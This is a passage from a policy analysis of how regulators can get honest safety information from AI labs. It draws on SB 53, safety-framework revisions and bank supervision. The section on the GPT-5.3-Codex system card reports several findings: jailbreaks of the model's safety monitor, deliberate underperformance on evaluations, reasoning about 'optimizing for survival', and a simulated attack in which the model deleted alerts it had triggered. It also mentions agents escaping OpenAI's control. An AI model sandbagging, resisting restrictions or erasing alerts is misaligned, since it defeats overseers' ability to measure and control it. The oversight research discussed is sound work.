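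| What the lab loses if officials catch it | Expected loss at a 10% chance of detection | Chance of detection above which honesty is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation: $1 million | $0.1 million | None: hiding always pays |
| 3% of a $1 billion turnover: $30 million | $3 million | None: hiding always pays |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover: $600 million | $60 million | About 8% |
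| SB 53 maximum plus $300 million in lost business | $30.1 million | About 17% |

Under SB 53, the lab would save money by hiding the result even if it knew that officials would find out. California would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to make hiding it more expensive than disclosing it, or more than 500 if the chance of detection were 10%. Tying the fine to turnover raises it greatly for a large company but may not raise it enough to deter a smaller one. These calculations use the maximum fines, and a court may impose much less.

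The formula assumes that a lab caught lying pays a fine but still launches on time. If officials would also delay the launch, the fine needed to make honesty worthwhile falls slightly, from $500 million to $450 million at a 10% chance of detection.

The last row of the table adds reputational loss. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models one source of it, with journalists who monitor how developers handle safety and tell users what they find. But telling the truth can hurt a company's reputation too. If admitting the 62% would lose the lab $40 million in sales on top of the delay, honesty would cost $90 million, and the necessary chance of detection would rise to about 30%. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping bad results confidential and publicly exposing companies that lie about them.

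The people who decide whether to lie may have different incentives from the company. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), notes that managers may get the benefits of misconduct while suffering few of the losses. For example, an executive who would get a $2 million bonus for an on-time launch might not care much about a fine that shareholders pay. But if the executive also risked prison or a ruined career, and would pay $30 million to avoid it, a 10% chance of detection would amount to an expected loss of $3 million, more than the bonus. The executive would then report the score even if the company would make more money by hiding it.

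Punishing executives for knowingly lying also gives them a reason to avoid learning the truth. They may discourage staff from telling them about bad results, then sign a false report without knowing it is false. Requiring them to look for bad results before signing would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

### Rewarding a company that confesses

Regulators can also encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for companies that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting. Authorities save money because they don't have to detect the people who come forward, and those people face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

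The discount on the fine has to be large enough to cover the other costs of confessing. Suppose the lab has left out a safeguard that its safety framework promised. It faces a $600 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, so hiding the violation costs it $60 million on average. If it confesses, it still loses $50 million from the delay, so it will come forward only if its fine is below $10 million. Under SB 53, hiding a single violation costs $100,000 on average, so even a full pardon wouldn't persuade the lab to accept the delay.

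Too much leniency weakens deterrence. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves a lab $55 million, but the lab expects to lose $60 million by doing so. It will keep the safeguard. If the regulator pardons everyone who confesses, the lab can leave out the safeguard, report itself, accept the $50 million delay and come out $5 million ahead. A reduced fine of just under $10 million would deter the lab and still give it a reason to confess if it broke the rule, but a real regulator wouldn't know the numbers so precisely. Leniency is probably safest for accidents that could happen to a careful company, since companies don't plan those to get a pardon.

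### Letting companies design their own controls

Regulators could avoid some arguments about disclosure if they told companies what to do. For the virus test, they might require a particular filter on the model's answers or set a maximum score. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines an alternative where the company must plan how to meet a public goal but can choose its own methods. SB 53 takes this approach by making a lab write a safety framework with thresholds the lab sets itself.

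Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that management-based regulation suits AI because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They suggest that regulators could demand to see documentation and training information, and that outside auditors could review companies' plans. They discuss a self-driving car that struck and killed a woman crossing a dark Arizona street in 2018, and suggest that an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing at night.

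There is some evidence that this kind of regulation works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states that made companies plan to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to plan for hazards. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that the benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies society's main approach to environmental protection. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and that it is unclear what counts as good management.

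Krawiec is more critical of compliance programmes, the internal rules and procedures meant to prevent misconduct. In several areas of American law, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that its programme is effective. Krawiec finds little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that many are mainly for show. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether the programme works. Dishonest companies can therefore buy protection from liability, and honest ones spend money on extra procedures in case something goes wrong. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

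SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Although the law does not reduce penalties for having a compliance programme, a lab with extensive written procedures may find it easier to argue that it was reasonable.

The food and pollution results do not necessarily contradict Krawiec. Officials can count people who get sick and measure what comes out of a chimney, so they have some chance of noticing that a plan doesn't work. But nobody can count the catastrophes an AI lab has prevented, so a regulator may be unable to tell a good safety framework from one that is just for show without seeing what staff did with it. Krawiec's warning is therefore probably the better guide for AI.

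### Five tests for a disclosure tool

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any way of getting information from a company.

1. **Who selects the evidence?** If the lab chooses, it can send the 38% run and leave out the rest. If an official chooses, the lab can still hide a bad run by keeping it off the list, so the official needs a way to check that the list is complete.

2. **Did the evidence exist before the request?** Engineers who save a test transcript in March don't know what an official will ask in June. Dates help, but they don't guarantee prompt disclosure. In the model in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, people with dated evidence release bad news only once it is too old to affect anyone's view of the present. Without dates, they sometimes delay good news to make it look fresh. Officials therefore need deadlines as well as dates.

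3. **Can someone check it independently?** An official could rerun the virus test on the same version of the model, or compare a lab's account of a training run with its cloud provider's bills. A signed statement from the lab adds little if nobody outside can test it.

4. **Does lying cost more than bad news?** Larger fines help, but so does a measured response to honest reports. A regulator that imposes a long delay after every bad result gives labs a stronger reason to hide the next one.

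5. **Can the company predict the check?** Say that a lab has doctored 10 of its 200 incident tickets, and that an official can recognise a doctored ticket by comparing it with the system's logs. If the official picks 20 tickets at random, there is about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the fakes. If the lab knows in advance which 20 the official will pick, it can make sure that all of them are genuine.

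## How reliable are the safety documents that AI labs already publish?

Published safety documents look weak by the five tests above, because the company picks the evidence, writes it up for outsiders and knows when they will read it. Even so, safety frameworks and system cards have helped outsiders spot promises that a company may have broken, and some contain results that embarrass the company. These documents are much less useful for establishing whether a company did what it said.

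### What the scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could make public about its model. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored highest, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored lowest. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, scored in the middle.

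The drop probably overstates any real decline. According to the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies, including xAI, for the first time. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, scored above average, but more transparent companies may have been more willing to sign. The index also measures whether a company has published information, not whether that information is true.

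Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks at what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), and checked four practices, including whether companies share usage information and report incidents. They found uneven progress and warn that information increasingly goes privately to officials under voluntary commitments and recent laws.

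Safety frameworks score even lower than general transparency. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria for how companies find, analyse, reduce and manage risk. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, triple the median, which implies a median of about 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because a typical company could have scored much higher by copying what its rivals had already promised.

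These grades assess what companies promise to do. Far fewer people have studied whether companies keep their promises, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reasons: most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and there are no standard outside audits.

### Promises that change between versions

A reader can hold a company to its framework only if the text stays the same or the changes are easy to see. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of frameworks from seven developers. For eight of those revisions, the company published some account of what it changed, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

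The company's account failed to identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of these, it mentioned the general kind of commitment that had changed, but for the other 118 (30% of all material changes) it didn't mention even that.

Google DeepMind's framework, for example, set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

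Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their accounts of the revisions, companies did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change.

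The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' coding differed from Zhu's mostly on whether a vague mention counts as announcing a change. Zhu does not claim that companies meant to hide anything, and anyone could have found the differences by comparing the two texts.

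That comparison is easy if the company publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. It did not publish one for the largest revision, and its announcement of that revision did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list each material change and its direction. SB 53 requires them to publish only the new text and a justification.

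### Did OpenAI break its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that possibility.

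A High rating triggers several safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A table in the framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" as a requirement "for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that works against its developer, for instance by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. The entry contains no further condition, but the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, discusses models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

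The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident that it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had put its main argument in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

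The critics have the better reading of the table, because the entry that imposes the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. But OpenAI did not invent the phrase "in conjunction with" to get out of trouble. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, read the table as the critics later did but added "probably", so at least one careful reader had doubts ten months before the release. OpenAI could have settled the matter by amending the framework before the launch, as the Midas Project argued, but instead it explained its intention in the same document that announced the model.

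OpenAI's reading would excuse it only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the evidence for that is thin. The company acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. In the same card, it described the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model crossed the line, but OpenAI handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out dangerous cyber skills, yet it went ahead without the safeguards against misalignment despite having no proper measure of autonomy.

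OpenAI's monitoring is less disputed. The company had monitored internal use for five months but reviewed the activity only after the event, and it wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation since. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the introduction to the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and the complaint's caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law.

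### Missing, late, vague or impossible to check

A legal duty to publish is most useful for ensuring that safety documents exist at all. Twelve companies had already published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, before the law required it. The law stops large developers from abandoning the practice, and it led Anthropic and OpenAI to write additional frameworks for regulators.

A lab's published documents can still lack parts of what those frameworks promise. In its governance framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and it had published assessments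 of both models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case officials would have to ask for them.

SB 53 now ties a company's report to the release of a new model, which should also make lateness easier to police, but companies can still argue about what counts as new. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. Deep Think then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher, writing for the Midas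 Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The Midas Project is not a neutral party, and Google's account may be right, but there isn't enough public documentation to tell.

The law has done little about vague commitments and may have encouraged them. OpenAI's High standard for misalignment requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk". According to the LessWrong analysis, a company could claim this at any level of danger. Anthropic now has two sets of promises. According to Gallagher, its voluntary policy is detailed, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Zhu also found no improvement in how openly companies announce changes. The companies' accounts left out 60% of material changes in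 the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, although eight revisions are too few to show what the law did.

xAI's experience shows why a company might prefer vague wording. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had written down a number. Ziosi and co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California faces in carrying out SB 53, and this is probably the cheapest improvement available to it.

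Requiring labs to publish safety documents has done little about claims that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI based its conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy partly on internal expert judgement, which readers of the model's system card cannot repeat. The card also summarises an internal report on cyber safeguards, which OpenAI has good reason not to publish because the full text might help attackers. Anthropic publishes a changelog for four versions of its compliance framework but has withdrawn the first three, which is harder to justify because readers cannot confirm the changes it lists.

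Honest companies may struggle with such judgements too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because declaring otherwise could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. An outsider would need the underlying test records to judge whether those decisions were reasonable.

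### What outsiders have learned anyway

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both the rule and an account of what it did. The framework was useful again in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that and what safeguards it planned. Without a published definition, OpenAI could have answered in any terms it chose. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

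A state can also enforce the claims that a lab publishes. In its November complaint, California contrasts OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with the allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

Some of the documents are frank. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes these findings:

- Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably got the system past its safety monitor, and 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and did not.
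- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak of its own. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.
- Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use.
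- During one simulated attack, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security system and deleted the alerts it had set off.

A company has little reason to invent bad results like these, so they are easier to believe than a favourable score. But they don't show that OpenAI published every bad result, and OpenAI itself decided that the testers' jailbreaks were not serious enough to delay the release. The card may be most useful to a regulator as a guide to what other evidence exists. It mentions an internal safeguards report, a review by the company's Safety Advisory Group and months of monitoring of employees' use. An official with the power to demand records could ask for each of these by name.

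## How do bank supervisors see inside a bank?

Bank examiners can ask for internal records by name, and they do so regularly, whether or not they suspect anything. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter. A bank with a state charter has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails.

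### From quarterly return to binding order

Examiners begin with figures the bank has already sent them. Every quarter, each bank files a call report, a standard form that lists its loans, deposits, income and losses. All banks report on the same basis, so a supervisor can notice, for instance, that one lender has half as many bad loans as its neighbours. AI labs choose their own tests and format, which makes such comparisons very hard.

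Federal law also requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, without first showing that anyone has broken a rule. In a typical visit, they pick some loans, read the original applications, check what the collateral is worth and ask loan officers why they approved the loans. They also read board minutes and internal audit reports.

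At the largest banks, the visit never really ends. Dedicated teams meet managers throughout the year and read the risk reports that executives use to run the business. A bank that doctored those reports would mislead its own executives too. (The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies in a somewhat similar way.)

Lying to an examiner is riskier than lying under SB 53. Anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's books to deceive examiners faces up to 30 years in prison, and corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five. Prosecutors have to prove intent, but the punishment falls on the people who lied, not only on shareholders.

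At the end of an examination, examiners give the bank a CAMELS rating, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013). The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5, and a worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium. Examiners also write up specific problems as "matters requiring attention", which the bank must correct by a deadline. If it doesn't, the supervisor can issue a binding order, fine the bank or remove its executives.

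Supervisors keep their ratings and findings confidential, and the bank is not allowed to publish them either. A bank can therefore admit a weakness to its examiners without frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. But outsiders can't tell how well the supervisors are doing their job. David Zaring, a legal scholar at Wharton, told Fortune (2025) that the secrecy makes sense to him, but that when supervisors say they are comfortable with a bank's accounting, "you often aren't really sure what they're looking at".

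### Why a bank can afford to be candid

Suppose a bank's lawyers investigate a billing error and write a memo concluding that the bank overcharged thousands of customers. The memo is privileged, so the customers can't get it if they sue. Then an examiner asks to see it. Under the ordinary rule, a company that shows a privileged document with an outsider loses the privilege, and most federal appeals courts that have considered the question make no exception when the outsider is the government. Under that rule, giving the examiner the memo would help customers who sue the bank.

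In 2006, Congress allowed banks to give privileged material to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision without losing the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The law did not originally cover the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in 2011. Banks worried that they might lose the privilege over papers they gave the bureau, and Congress added it to the law in 2012.

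The 2006 rule gives banks more reason to be honest without raising any fine. If the memo would have added $80 million to what customers could win in court, the bank no longer risks that $80 million by showing it to the examiner. Customers can still prove the overcharging from their own statements, because the rule doesn't hide the underlying facts. The rule also doesn't settle whether a supervisor can force a bank to hand over privileged papers. The agencies maintain that they can, and many bank lawyers disagree.

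Section 1828(x) may help some AI labs. It protects "any person" who submits information to a state bank supervisor as part of that supervisor's regulatory work, and New York put its AI office inside the department that supervises its banks. A lab could argue that the rule covers a privileged incident report it gives to New York, though a court might disagree because Congress plainly had banks in mind. A lab that gave the same report to California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't make that argument.

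Banks could also fear being sued for filing a suspicious activity report. When a bank detects signs of money laundering or another crime, it generally has 30 days to file one with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The requirement usually applies when at least $5,000 is involved, but there is no minimum if the suspect works for the bank. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting, including claims of defamation or breach of confidence, and forbids them to tell the customer about the report. An employee can therefore report suspected laundering on fairly weak evidence. Without that protection, a cautious lawyer would probably soften the report or advise against filing it.

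The shield doesn't excuse a bank that took part in the crime. It also gives banks a reason to report too much, since they can get into serious trouble for missing a criminal but none for filing a needless report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they did not have to document a decision not to file. That will save a lot of defensive paperwork, but an examiner who later asks why a bank didn't report a customer may find no record of the reasons.

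### Surprise visits to Italian banks

Supervisors tend to inspect banks that already look weak, so we can learn little about what inspectors find by simply comparing inspected banks with all the others. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using the way the Bank of Italy chose which small mutual banks to inspect between 2010 and 2017.

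Each year, officials screened out the healthier banks, which left about 143 eligible for inspection. A confidential algorithm then ranked these using factors such as region, organisation and the date of the last inspection. On average, officials had enough staff to inspect only 77, leaving 66 uninspected. Since the ranking did not predict how healthy an eligible bank was, the 66 are a reasonable guide to what would have happened at the other 77 without an inspection.

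The banks did not know whether they were on the list or when inspectors might come. A team of about five inspectors stayed for an average of 66 days. They could read material that never appears in a bank's monthly returns, such as credit applications, internal documents and emails with borrowers, and could make the bank reclassify a loan.

After an inspection, reported bad loans rose by 3% to 4% compared with those at eligible banks that were not inspected. For the average bank, which had about €38 million in bad loans, that is a little over €1 million. The paper also gives a figure of 12%, which is the same increase added up over four quarters. The rise came in the first quarter after the inspection, and the two groups had followed similar paths until then, so the wider economy is unlikely to explain it.

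An increase of 3% or 4% is real but modest. The banks may have already reported most of their bad loans, or the inspectors may have missed some. Part of the increase may also come from inspectors taking a stricter view of doubtful loans that the bank had described honestly. The selection wasn't fully random, because officials added about seven banks to each year's plan by hand, sometimes after a whistleblower's tip. The results also don't cover healthier banks, which the first screening removed.

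The inspections changed the banks' behaviour as well as their accounts. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more people to monitor lending and cut credit to the firms whose loans had turned out to be bad. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2022) found something similar in Portugal, where the authorities ran two largely unexpected inspection programmes in 2012 and 2013. It reports that an inspected bank became 20% less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because lenders keep rolling over their debts.

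Inspections may work even when banks know they are coming. In 2021 and 2022, the European Central Bank gave 22 large banks formal notice before inspecting their commercial property loans. Its inspectors still found many property valuations that were out of line with the market. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, compared the effects of these inspections with those of a desk-based review of 15 other banks. The inspected banks set aside more money against their bad property loans and were still doing so eight quarters later. After the desk review, the improvement faded within two quarters. The central bank had picked the banks for their risks, so the comparison doesn't prove cause. The on-site inspections also typically ended in binding demands, so it is hard to separate the effect of those demands from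 the effect of reading the files.

Remote checks are cheaper, and some evidence suggests that they also work. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) found that when Brazil's central bank acted on problems its software had detected, the banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* studied an unexpected cut in the Fed's remote surveillance of some American banks. Those banks then did more to manage their reported earnings, and their share prices fell by about 7% relative to the book value of their equity. This suggests that the government's checks had been useful to shareholders.

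### When a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The international Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. If a bank's model gives a borrower a lower probability of default, the bank can hold less capital against the loan. An AI lab is in much the same position when the result of its own evaluation determines which safeguards its safety framework requires.

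Researchers can check banks' risk estimates using large loans, because several banks often share one loan and each reports its own figure for the same borrower. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the reports of 15 large banks on nearly 15,000 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Across a loan portfolio, their estimates of the chance of default could be as much as a percentage point lower than those of high-capital banks. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change the risk-weighted amount, on which the capital requirement depends, by a third.

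The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders know least. Both findings make it less likely that banks with little capital were simply more optimistic. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as one would expect if they were keeping some of what they knew out of the estimates.

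Germany introduced the new rules one portfolio at a time, so a company could borrow from one bank whose estimate of its chance of default already determined the capital requirement for the loan, and from another whose estimate did not yet. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the two estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimated chance of default was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the capital requirement. At the median, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest rates on those loans, so they seem to have had a fair idea of the real risk.

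Behn and co-authors calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the requirement had used actual defaults. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, the default estimates for existing customers did not change significantly. The worst underestimates were for loans that the banks made after the reform. The most likely explanation is that banks had less reason to build unfavourable information into their models once low estimates became valuable. The gap could have arisen without anyone falsifying a number, so an examiner who searched the files for altered figures could easily have found nothing wrong.

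Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared the risk that banks reported with their later trading losses. Banks that trade securities report a "value at risk", a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Over a quarter of 63 trading days, a truthful bank should exceed its figure about 0.63 times on average, however risky its trades are. If a bank's losses exceed the figure much more often than that, the figure was too low.

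Across 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, a bank's losses exceeded its own figure an average of 0.54 times a quarter, which looks consistent with honest reporting. But the average was 0.09 in the calm years before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit every bank at once, but a bank that was unusually badly prepared for the crisis could have lost capital and had a bad model without trying to deceive anyone.

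To address that possibility, Begley and co-authors looked at the penalties. Regulators sort banks by how often their losses exceeded their figures in the past year. Up to four breaches is "green", and five to nine is "yellow", which brings extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks that had just entered the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model is unlikely to get suddenly worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but a bank in the yellow zone already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose from another breach. A penalty that jumps at one threshold may deter a company only until it crosses it.

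In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6.2 billion while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had dozens of examiners based at the bank. A Senate investigation found that a new model had roughly halved the reported value at risk of the traders' unit a few months earlier, and that the bank had left figures about the unit out of its reports to the OCC.

In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that simpler rules, such as a limit on total borrowing relative to capital, have advantages over rules that rely on banks' models. A simple limit treats safe and risky loans alike, but it gives the bank far less to adjust. AI regulators have no simple substitute for an evaluation. Defaults and trading losses can show that a bank underestimated its risk, but AI regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to show that a lab did. They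 could, however, recreate the comparison that shared loans allow by having several teams test the same model.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. Both problems were public, and the bank reported the bond losses in its published accounts.

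In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first but also its own supervisors. The supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and when they found problems, they did too little to get them fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in three successive years, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank collapsed.

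Management had meanwhile made the risk look smaller by changing the bank's model in April 2022 to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. According to the review, the evidence for this assumption was poor. The reported risk fell, although the bank still owned the same bonds and owed the same deposits.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review and gave a political explanation for the delay. The blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes his conclusion that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" had weakened supervision by lowering standards. Staff described pressure to collect more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the policy changed, rejected this account, and the Fed's own review is hardly neutral evidence about which of its leaders was at fault.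 There is less room to dispute that the examiners had the information for more than a year and mostly used it to write further findings.

### Whose interests does an examiner serve?

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Capture is hard to measure because an examiner who seems lenient may just have visited a good bank. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this problem by using a rule that makes state and federal examiners take turns at the same state-chartered bank on a fixed schedule. A bank's health shouldn't depend on whose turn it is. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study's main sample covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

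Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners were more likely to raise it. The gap was widest for the quality of management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. Some began to tidy up their books as the federal visit approached, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in ratings. More banks failed in states where the state examiners were especially lenient.

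In the 2012 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of this to capture by the industry. By 2013 they had found better explanations. State examiners went easier on banks when local unemployment was high, and some states had too little money and too few trained staff. The researchers found no support in the data for the "revolving door", the idea that examiners are lenient because they hope for a job at a bank. A regulator can therefore give a misleadingly good report without being corrupt, out of sympathy for the town. Regulators in California may face a similar temptation, because many AI companies have their offices and pay their taxes there.

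Depending on a bank for revenue can also compromise its supervisor. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, supplied between 12% and 15% of the revenue of its main federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. It could have switched to a different regulator by changing its charter. Large AI developers will fund New York's AI office, and because there are so few of them, each will pay a sizeable share, though they can't switch to another regulator in the same state.

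Examiners who spend years in one bank's offices may also start to see its problems as its managers do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what had gone wrong with its supervision, and in 2009 he reported that it had been too deferential to the banks. The Bank of Italy tries to get local knowledge without this drawback. When it inspected mutual banks, a typical team had three members from Rome and two from the local branch, and a local inspector could not lead the team. Rotating examiners between AI labs would also help keep them independent, but there are only a few leading labs, and each new examiner would need months to learn how one works.

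### American supervision since 2025

The people running American bank supervision now think examiners have focused on the wrong things. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, pointed out that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings even though nearly all met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. She concluded that examiners cared too much about procedure.

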